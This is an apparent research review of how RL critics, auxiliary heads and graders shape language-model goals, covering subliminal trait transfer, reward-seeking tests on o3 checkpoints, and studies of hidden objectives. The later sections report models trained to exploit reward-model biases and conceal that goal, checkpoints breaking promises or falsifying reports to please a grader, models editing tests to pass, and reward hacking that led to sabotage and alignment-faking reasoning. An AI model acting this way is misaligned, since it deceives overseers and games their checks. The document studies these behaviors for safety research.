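Garcin and colleagues' separate networks are a closer match for large language models than the shared networks used in CoinRun, because language models often have a separate critic. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave their terminal agent a second full-size network as its critic. However, they used λ = 1, which removes one source of bias in the advantages.

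Language models can misgeneralize much as the CoinRun agent did. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was correct, but the model learned to choose by position, and this shift carried over to data outside the training set.

The PPO critic in preliminary experiments for *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) missed the steps where errors occurred, as did the critics that Wang and colleagues tested. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) recovers information about expected reward from the language model policy's own internal states and uses it for the baseline that a critic would normally provide, so discarding the critic doesn't remove all such information from the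 model. But the presence of this information doesn't reveal the policy's goal. In CoinRun, the layers shared by the policy and critic also contained enough information for the critic to predict reward, and the policy used them to do something else.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, tests the goals of a language model's critic and policy separately. Researchers could run such a test in the multiple-choice setting. They could train a model with PPO while the correct answer is always A, then move the correct answer. They would record which answer the policy chooses and whether the critic predicts more reward after A or after the correct answer. Repeating the training with a different critic but the same rewards would show whether the critic had influenced the policy's choice.

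### Agents that keep their critic

Some agents use a critic to choose actions after training. Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* describes an agent that makes plans, predicts their results with a world model, and judges how desirable those results are with a learned value function (the critic). Its goals therefore depend on the current state of the value function. Even if the reward function is perfect, the value function may overrate a kind of plan that never came up in training, and the agent will then tend to carry out that plan.

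An agent that looked one step ahead and moved wherever CoinRun's critic predicted the most reward would probably have ignored the coin and stopped at the wall, but the actual policy walked through the wall. So the same critic can largely determine one agent's behavior while being a poor guide to another's.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied this idea to language models. They kept the critic after PPO and used it to search through possible continuations before choosing each token. At every step, the search explores the token with the highest

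Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average reward that the critic predicts for continuations starting with that token, adjusted for the KL penalty. p is the probability that the policy gives the token, N and n are the numbers of times the search has visited the current text and that token, respectively, and c is a constant.

In one example, the task was to continue a gloomy sentence on a positive note. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", but the search chose "person". With illustrative values of c = 1 and N = 16, suppose "bad" has a probability of 0.6, a Q of 0.2 and 10 visits, while "person" has a probability of 0.1, a Q of 0.7 and 2 visits. The formula gives 0.42 for "bad" and 0.83 for "person", so the search explores "person" next. If the critic had set the Q for "person" 0.6 too low, the total for "person" would have been 0.23 and the search would have stayed with "bad". An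 error in the critic can therefore change the output directly, without further training.

In the experiments, using the critic to guide a search raised the success rate at steering sentiment by about 30 percentage points, reduced toxicity by 34%, and raised the win rate in human comparisons of chatbot replies by 5 points. The policy's weights were the same with and without the search, so a safety test of the policy alone would not have covered the system that produced these outputs.

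Replacing the critic can also make a planning agent much worse. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the value function with an alternative on 18 datasets and changed nothing else. Average success fell by about 20 percentage points, although it rose from 1% to 9% on one difficult task.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planning agent judges outcomes with a biased reward model, a more accurate world model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. The same reasoning applies to a biased critic.

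Search can also hide a critic's errors. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. It learned to play perfectly, but its value predictions were sometimes badly wrong, mostly in positions it had rarely or never visited. In some positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value function predicted a loss. The policy and value function shared most of their layers, but the training loss scored them separately and didn't require them to agree.

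Searching many positions doesn't always remove a program's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an attacking program beat the Go program KataGo even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. That result alone doesn't show whether the value predictions, the policy or both caused the losses.

An agent that keeps learning can often correct its critic, because acting on a wrong prediction produces a reward that differs from the prediction. This doesn't work if the mistake leads to something irreversible, or if the critic wrongly rates a situation so low that the agent never enters it.

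*Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests that when a critic governs an agent, developers may find it easier to read and edit values in the critic than in the rest of the system. That is plausible for agents that use their critic to plan. In an ordinary PPO model, editing the critic after training would not change the deployed policy's behavior, because the policy runs without the critic.

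## What do auxiliary heads leave in shared weights?

A critic or other auxiliary head that shares layers with the policy changes those layers directly through its own loss, and the changes remain after developers remove the head.

### The gradient of the combined loss

Let θ be the weights of the shared layers (the trunk), φ those of the policy's output layer, and ψ those of the auxiliary head. Training minimizes

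L = L_policy(θ, φ) + c · L_aux(θ, ψ)

where c sets how much the side task counts. The gradients are

policy's output layer: ∇φ L_policy

auxiliary head: c · ∇ψ L_aux

trunk: ∇θ L_policy + c · ∇θ L_aux

After many steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the trunk's weights are

θ_end = θ_start − η · Σ ∇θ L_policy − η · c · Σ ∇θ L_aux

Deleting the head removes ψ but leaves both sums in θ. Subtracting the second sum afterward would not give the policy that training without the head would have produced, because each policy gradient in the first sum depends on weights that the auxiliary loss had already changed and on attempts that the changed policy made.

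Suppose the trunk produces two features and a value head predicts the reward as 0.5 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. If the prediction is 0.4 too high, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is 2 · 0.4 · (0.5, −0.2) = (0.4, −0.16). Training therefore pushes the first feature down and the second up. If the policy's output layer uses the first feature to make an apology more likely, the policy will apologize less in similar contexts, whether or not apologies earn reward.

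At λ = 1, a separate critic's errors cancel on average in the policy's updates. A value head's loss also sends gradients into the trunk it shares with the policy. Whatever λ is, those gradients average to zero only once the head's predictions are right on average, and by then they have already changed the trunk.

Developers can block this route by detaching the gradient, which means treating the features as constants when computing the auxiliary loss. The term c · ∇θ L_aux then becomes zero, so the head can use the trunk's features but its loss does not alter them.

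### Value heads in current training libraries

Sharing a trunk was once a standard choice for language models too. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for older versions of TRL, a widely used training library, includes instructions to load the policy with a value head attached. The class used to load it adds the value head beside the layer that predicts the next token.

Current libraries mostly keep the policy and critic in separate networks. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* now takes the value model as a separate network, though the library lists PPO as experimental. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes the policy and critic as two independently optimized models. In verl, another open library, the critic runs as its own worker with its own optimizer. According to NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the critic has the same architecture as the policy and runs on the same GPUs,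 but it has its own weights, loss and optimizer.

For models trained this way, the value loss's gradient never reaches the policy's weights. The critic can still affect the policy through the advantage, since Hugging Face and NVIDIA both set λ to 0.95 by default, while OpenRLHF sets it to 1. Five of OpenRLHF's six algorithms use no critic. Closed labs may train differently, and a model trained with the older TRL code could still carry changes from its value head.

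### Sharing value information on purpose

Game-playing agents often do better when the value loss shapes the policy's features. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, designed an algorithm to get this benefit with less interference between the two losses. It trains separate policy and value networks with PPO for a while, then pauses for an auxiliary phase. In that phase, a second value head on the policy network learns to predict reward, with the loss

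L_joint = L_aux + β_clone · KL(π_old ‖ π)

where L_aux is the head's squared error and π_old is the policy just before the phase. The KL term keeps the policy's outputs nearly the same while its features change. Cobbe and colleagues note that the extra head's only purpose is to train the policy's features.

The algorithm learned from fewer attempts than PPO in nearly all 16 Procgen games. The extra training also made the critic more accurate, but the better features seemed to matter more. Running auxiliary phases too often hurt performance, probably because each one disturbed the policy despite the KL term. A version with a single shared network that detached the value gradient outside auxiliary phases did almost as well as the version with two networks.

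Comparing the policy's outputs before and after an auxiliary phase would therefore reveal little, at least on situations in the training data. The KL term covers only those situations, so the policy's behavior could change more elsewhere. Later training then builds on the altered features.

A critic's mistakes can also enter the features this way. The head's targets come from GAE, and each target is the advantage plus the critic's own prediction. Adding that prediction back removes the −e(t) term from the earlier formula for the error in the advantage. Without discounting, this leaves

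error in the target = (1 − λ) · [e(t+1) + λ · e(t+2) + λ² · e(t+3) + …]

If the critic overrates a long stretch of a game by 0.2, the targets near the start of that stretch are almost 0.2 too high, and the policy's features adapt to predict the inflated values. At λ = 1, the targets contain only actual rewards.

*DNA* (2022) kept the idea, adding a separate phase that transfers what the value network has learned into the policy network. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Phasic Policy Gradient as distilling the value network into the policy's feature layers while keeping the policy's outputs the same. The published tests measure game scores, so they provide little evidence about whether the added value information changes an agent's goals.

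### Multi-token prediction

The modules that DeepSeek and other labs use to predict tokens beyond the next one are probably the most common auxiliary heads in large language models today. Their loss also trains the shared weights unless developers block its gradients.

This effect remains after developers drop the modules. If they keep the modules for speculative decoding and the full model checks every drafted token properly, bad drafts slow generation but don't change the distribution of the text.

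These modules are also less likely than a value head to learn from wrong targets during pretraining, because their targets are the actual next words in the training text. Any unwanted effect would have to come from the side task, for example if predicting several tokens ahead made a model better at planning in ways that matter for safety. To measure such an effect, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the modules, and benchmark scores alone wouldn't be enough to detect it.

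### Learning digits from meaningless outputs

The clearest evidence that an unused head can transmit a trait comes from a small experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) in *Subliminal learning*. They use the term when a student network acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

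The teacher and student networks each take a small image as input and have two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits 0 to 9. The other three have no meaning, and the teacher's training ignores them. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 labeled images. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, but it is trained to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training uses no images of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit outputs.

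The researchers then show the student real digits and read its outputs for the ten digits. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. In the original experiment, the student exceeded 50%. In Kitkana and Arora's runs, it averaged 55.3%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

The weights of the student's digit outputs never change, so the ability must come from the layers below. For example, a toy network might have one shared weight w, a task output of 4w and a meaningless output of 2w. If training on the task raises the teacher's w from 1 to 1.5, its task output rises from 4 to 6 and its meaningless output from 2 to 3. A student that also starts at w = 1 can match the 3 only by moving w to 1.5, which raises its task output to 6 as well. A student whose meaningless output is −w would have to move w to −3 to match the 3, and its task output would then be −12 rather than the teacher's 6.

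Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this explanation on a network with one hidden layer by freezing different parts of the student:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same start, only the shared layers learn | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the meaningless outputs' own weights learn | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
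| No training | 8.4% |

The third and last rows match exactly because training only the extra outputs' weights can't affect the digit outputs at all.

### The theorem and its conditions

Cloud and colleagues also proved a general result. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs the student copies respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about J·Δ. If the student takes one small gradient step to match them under a squared-error loss, its weights move by

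δ = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

and the overlap between the two movements is

δ · Δ = η · ‖J · Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If Δ was a single gradient step that lowered the teacher's loss on some task, the student's step lowers the student's loss on that task too. The exception is J·Δ = 0, when the teacher's training did not change the copied outputs.

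The guarantee holds only if the student and teacher share a starting point and the steps are small, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that it doesn't cover a full training run, because J changes as the weights change. In their tests, students learned more as the teacher moved further from the starting point, but less once it had moved very far.

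At each step of a full run, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for copying the meaningless outputs with the gradient for recognizing digits. The gradients pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. Over roughly 300 updates, this small overlap was enough to improve digit recognition. When they removed it from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still copied the three outputs just as well.

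As a defense, this is limited because it requires labeled examples of the trait the developer wants to keep out. Liminal training needs no such examples. It penalizes the student for moving away from its starting outputs early in training, but it lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

Li and colleagues derived how a step on the copied outputs, which they call ghost outputs, changes the digit outputs. In the simplest case, with one example and one step for each network,

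change in the digit outputs ∝ −M · Mᵀ · (gradient of the teacher's loss)

where M depends on the output weights and on how the shared features respond to both kinds of input. A matrix of the form M·Mᵀ can weaken the teacher's lesson or remove parts of it, but it can't reverse it. Over many steps, other terms appear, and Li and colleagues argue that they average out. That is an assumption, though the overlap they measured did stay positive through a noisy run.

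The formula also predicts that fewer ghost outputs will transmit less, because the rank of M can't exceed their number. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of ghost outputs increased from one and leveled off somewhere between five and ten. Noise images worked better than real digits, apparently because they activate a wider range of features.

### Language models need another explanation

Subliminal learning also occurs in language models, where the trait usually passes through generated text. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a hidden preference for cats wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named the cat as its favorite animal 91% of the time. The rate was 3% for both the original model and a copy trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

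The theorem doesn't fit the usual version of this experiment well, because the teacher often gets its preference from an instruction in its prompt. Its weights are then the same as the student's, and Δ is zero. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, which is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. They also found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers builds a similar vector into the student.

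To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the effect on students. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the student's preference. Across 16 animals, when steering failed to create a preference for an animal in the original model, that preference also failed to transfer through the numbers. They don't claim that the vector explains everything.

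Their results differ from the digit experiment in two ways. The effect appeared only with low-rank training, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Training all the weights didn't produce it in any of three models. The effect also required an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, whereas in the digit networks a single step of plain gradient descent was enough. Other researchers report success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. These differences don't contradict the theorem, because an effect can have the guaranteed direction and still be too small to notice.

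Both accounts explain why the teacher and student usually have to be the same model. In the steering-vector account, different models represent the same concept by different directions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network, whose quirks connect a preference to small shifts in the numbers it generates. A student can learn the preference from those shifts only if it has the same quirks.

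### How far this carries over to value heads

The digit experiment shows that outputs nobody uses can transmit an ability through shared layers, but not that value heads in production transmit harmful traits. A typical value head differs from the experiment in ways that mostly make such transmission less likely.

First, the student in the experiment copies a network that already has the trait. A value head trained to predict actual rewards has no such teacher. The setup is closer to the experiment if the value head's targets include another critic's predictions, and closer still if that critic started from the same weights as the policy. NVIDIA's library loads the critic from the same model as the policy by default, but PPO never trains the policy to match the critic's outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply.

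A value head also has only one output. Li and colleagues trained student language models to match a cat-loving teacher's internal state on a few randomly chosen dimensions out of 3,584. Students that matched one dimension chose the cat about 6% of the time, hardly more often than the original model, while those that matched two to five chose it 50% to 63% of the time. These results suggest that a head that predicts whole tokens could transmit far more than a value head.

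The inputs matter as well, because a value head trains on ordinary prompts and replies, which may not expose the trait in question. Zhang and Chen tested something similar with networks that recognized both digits and clothing. They trained a teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to copy only its digit outputs, on images of digits. The student started with the weights the teacher had before it learned the confusion. Students with four hidden units picked up about 41% of the teacher's error rate, with wide variation. Wider networks passed on less, and two small convolutional networks passed on almost nothing. The amount passed on depended more on how visible the confusion was through the digit outputs than on how severe it was.

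Through ordinary training, a value head with wrong targets could still distort the features that the policy uses. The direction of this effect is hard to predict. If the head learns that flattery earns reward, the trunk will probably represent flattery more clearly, but the policy's output layer could use that information to increase or reduce flattery. In CoinRun, the policy and critic shared most of their layers and still learned different goals.

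Researchers could isolate the head's effect on shared weights by adapting the flattery test proposed earlier for separate critics. They would train a language model with GRPO, so that no critic influences the advantages, but attach a value head to the trunk and add the bonus for flattery to the head's targets. A control run would be identical except that the head's gradient would not reach the trunk. If the two versions differed consistently in flattery across several seeds, the head could only have caused the difference by changing the shared layers. For current open models, this test is a lower priority than testing the grader, because many developers avoid critics and the main libraries keep critics separate from the policy. It would matter more if labs returned to shared trunks to save memory, or began adding heads that predict safety-relevant properties of the text.

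## Can training teach a policy to please its grader?

A language model can learn about graders from text as well as from the scores it receives. For example, it can learn that reward models tend to overrate long answers. If training teaches the model to act on such beliefs, it may adopt behavior that no grader rewarded, and may continue that behavior after developers have discarded the grader.

### Copying a bias or acting on a belief

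Suppose a reward model overrates recipes that contain chocolate, and the policy trained against it starts putting chocolate in its recipes. Training may have just reinforced a habit, or the policy may add chocolate because it believes that reward models give chocolate higher scores. To tell which, researchers could let the policy read that reward models also give higher scores to code blocks. It would start adding code blocks if it acts on its beliefs about reward models, but would not change its behavior if it only has a habit.

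The formula for the ideal policy accounts only for the habit. It predicts no increase in code blocks if the reward model gives them no undeserved bonus. But the formula treats every reply separately, while a real network often generalizes from rewarded behavior to related behavior.

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. People often confuse it with reward hacking, but *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. A game-playing program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward model. A coding model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it noticed that it could cheat on the tests but solved the problem properly because it reasoned that a grader would probably catch it.

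Reward-seeking therefore doesn't require a flawed grader. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, pleasing it and doing what they want look the same during training, just as running right and fetching the coin did in CoinRun. Developers who examined the reward model directly would find nothing wrong with it.

### A model built to please reward models

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately gave a model this kind of goal. They worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and started from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as overrating recipes with chocolate, preferring an unidiomatic style of variable names in Python, and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Training had three stages:

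- Synthetic documents: the model continued its pretraining on made-up news articles, paper abstracts and company memos that presented all 52 biases as real.
- Demonstrations: the researchers fine-tuned it on about 70,000 replies that exploited 47 of the biases wherever possible. They left out any example to which one of the other five could have applied.
- Reinforcement learning: they rewarded the model with a simulated reward model that had the 47 biases but not the other five.

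One of the 47 biases was that reward models supposedly give lower scores to replies that admit to being influenced by reward models' errors. Reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal, so the model learned to hide that goal.

To measure how far the model generalized, Marks and colleagues calculated for each bias

exploitation rate = replies that exploit the bias / replies to which the bias could apply

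Training on the documents hardly changed this rate. The rate rose substantially during the two later stages, both for the 47 trained biases and for the five held-out ones, which neither stage reinforced.

The researchers also introduced new biases after training. They showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and then asked about a different article. The model sometimes added an unnecessary code block to its answer. Because it might simply have become more suggestible, they took the rate at which it adopted the new biases and subtracted the rate at which it adopted preferences attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians. The difference was near zero before fine-tuning and rose throughout it.

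The model showed much less of this behavior when it wasn't trained on the documents, so the generalization depended on what it had learned from them about reward models. Demonstrations weren't necessary, but they helped the model produce the rewarded behavior often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Two other choices of held-out biases gave similar results.

These experiments show that a language model can acquire such a goal, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it. The researchers wrote the beliefs into the training data, rewarded the model for acting on dozens of them, and trained it to conceal this. In an ordinary run, the model would have to learn accurate beliefs about its grader from other sources, and training would have to reward it for acting on them.

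An open replication changed both the model and the training method. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave the same documents to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and held out five of the 51 biases. They sampled several replies to each prompt, and an automated judge scored each reply by how many biases it exploited. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring replies over the two lowest-scoring ones.

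After DPO training, the model again exploited held-out biases more often. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies alone did not generalize this way, perhaps because a pair of replies shows more clearly which feature raised the score. DPO uses no separate reward model, so the model learned to please reward models without training against one.

### Four teams look for the hidden goal

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to audit their model without telling them how it was trained. The teams had to explain why the model tended to end poems with verses about the poem itself, one of the held-out biases, and to list related behavior. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

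| Team | What it could use | Result | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the goal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the goal | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the goal | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Only the model's replies | Failed | More than 14 | More than 70 |

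The hours for the successful teams measure the time until they discovered the documents about reward models. Only about 450 of the 4.5 million pretraining sequences they received, or one in 10,000, were such documents.

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The one researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behavior, which activated a feature related to reward model bias. Other examples that activated this feature led the researcher to the documents. A simple search for text with a similar meaning could have found them too.

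Team 3 began the model's replies with words that suggested private notes about what not to mention, then let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and the fictional Oxford study credited with discovering the biases. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found one of the documents by searching for a recurring made-up name.

Team 4 identified less than 15% of the biased behavior. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behavior into the model directly. The other teams could see that the data contained no examples of some of these behaviors, which pointed to a common cause.

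This audit may have been easier than a real one because the training data stated the crucial beliefs outright. It may also have been harder in one respect, because the model was trained to hide its goal and most models aren't. Examining the simulated reward model would have revealed the 47 biases it rewarded, but not the five held-out ones or the goal that connected all 52.

The replication suggests that questioning the model may work even less well than it did for these teams. The original model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when asked to complete a description of an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues found that neither method worked on their model once they had trained it to conceal its goal.

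### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test for reward-seeking in a model that was not deliberately built to seek reward by changing what it believes about its grader and seeing whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed such a test at Apollo Research and OpenAI, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

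The simplest way to change the belief is to describe the grader in the prompt. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4. But a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test and choose the answer that makes it look good. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, as Marks and colleagues had done.

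A single new belief isn't enough either. If a model reads that its grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, it may infer that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party and trained two copies of the model:

- Copy A read that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary loops.
- Copy B read the reverse.

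grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

If copy A uses comprehensions 70% of the time and copy B 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points, and the model follows the grader more than the users. A negative gap means it follows the users more. If it ignores both, or gives them equal weight, the gap is zero.

The full test covered three coding style choices: comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling. It compared every pair of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. With six pairs, three style choices and two directions, the test used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, which described what the parties preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

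To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training and to the original model, which already leaned toward the grader. The documents could still have made one party more persuasive than another, so a change in the gap during training is better evidence than the size of any single gap.

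### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues ran the test on four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew against all three other parties, while the gaps between those parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main sets.

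The task about promises also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the job. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
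|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy at 87%, so telling it that the grader wanted the task finished changed little, perhaps because it already assumed so. Telling it that the grader wanted honesty had a large effect, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the opposite. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

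No grader scored the copies after they read the documents. The late checkpoint adjusted its honesty to suit a fictional grader it had only read about. A tendency like this doesn't depend on the network that scored the model during training, so discarding that network would not remove it.

The gap might have grown for other reasons, such as later checkpoints absorbing documents better, or reasoning for longer and so recalling them more often. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the results. However, they studied only one run and didn't compare it with one that used different graders, so the increase may have come from errors in the graders, the amount of reinforcement learning, or both.

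The checkpoints also differ from the model OpenAI released in that they did not receive safety training. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper expects such training to make a model give more weight to the leadership's wishes. That is plausible, but safety training also uses graders, and a reward-seeking model might learn from it only that graders reward honesty in certain situations.

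Other models also reason about their graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. This is evidence that the representation influenced the model's behavior, but Anthropic did not test cases where the grader's wishes conflicted with anyone else's.

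### Does reward hacking make a model more reward-seeking?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each one with its original version on short Python tasks where it could use either comprehensions or loops. For gpt-oss-120b, this reward-hacking training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had also judged that the training had a weaker effect on Kimi.

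The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why the models changed their coding style. Training on tasks with flawed scoring had apparently taught gpt-oss-120b to pay more attention to graders in general. Errors in a learned reward model might have the same effect if the policy can recognize and exploit them, but this experiment didn't test that.

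Even a large gap doesn't mean that a model wants reward for its own sake. One argument in the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* is that o3 seems to want to solve the task in certain coding contexts, and probably wouldn't take direct control of its reward if it could. The same argument includes the concession that reinforcement learning may make sufficiently capable models partly concerned with how they are judged during training.

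Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The difference matters when no grader is present, because a model that seeks approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep behaving well. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an unanswered question whether reward-seeking models are harder to align, and says the case for expecting this is strongest for models that please their overseers to do something else later.

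### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 4, 2026 report by vigji, tested for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The project, part of the AI safety training course ARENA, compared Olmo before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks such as unit tests provide the score. The increase in reward-seeking did not replicate.

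Model size and training length may help explain the difference. The models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) have 7 and 32 billion parameters. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3 or the length of its training run, but o3 is probably much larger and its run was probably much longer. A less capable model may represent its grader less clearly, and a shorter run gives it less opportunity to benefit from representing its grader.

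The order of training also differed, as Olmo went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RLVR. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* tracked how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. These remarks were very rare in pretraining, became more common with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and increased again with RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled them in the 32-billion-parameter model. RLVR evidently changed something related to pleasing a grader, although recognizing a test isn't the same thing. A longer run might have produced a measurable grader gap.

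A small study could also miss a modest effect. If each copy writes 300 replies and uses comprehensions about half the time, chance alone gives the gap between two copies a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A change in the gap between two checkpoints involves four copies, so its margin is about 11 points. An increase like the one in gpt-oss-120b would be obvious, but one like Kimi's would be close to that margin. For o3, each average gap rested on roughly 25,000 replies, which would be hard to match in a course project. Even that many replies wouldn't remove the variation between fine-tuning runs.

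Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the test worked reliably. They warn that finding no effect on a new model may only mean that the recipe failed. One way to check would be to train Olmo to edit its tests, as Redwood did with the other models, and see whether the grader gap grows. If it did, the original result would be much stronger evidence that Olmo's ordinary training had not made it reward-seeking. For now, the result is some evidence that RLVR doesn't always have a large effect, but it doesn't contradict the findings on o3.

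### From cheating on tests to broader misalignment

Rewarding a model for cheating can also lead to misbehavior unrelated to pleasing a grader. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tasks, using either synthetic documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

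The flaw was in how these environments scored answers, not in a learned reward model. A program that didn't work could get full reward by exiting before the tests ran and reporting success, or by returning an object that compared as equal to any expected answer.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it became misaligned in situations where training had not rewarded misbehavior. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned while hiding harmful aims. It also cooperated with people with malicious plans.

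In inoculation prompting, the researchers kept the scoring the same but added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to be the kind that does harmful things, as cheating against its developers' wishes does. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did using a wider variety of situations in safety training.

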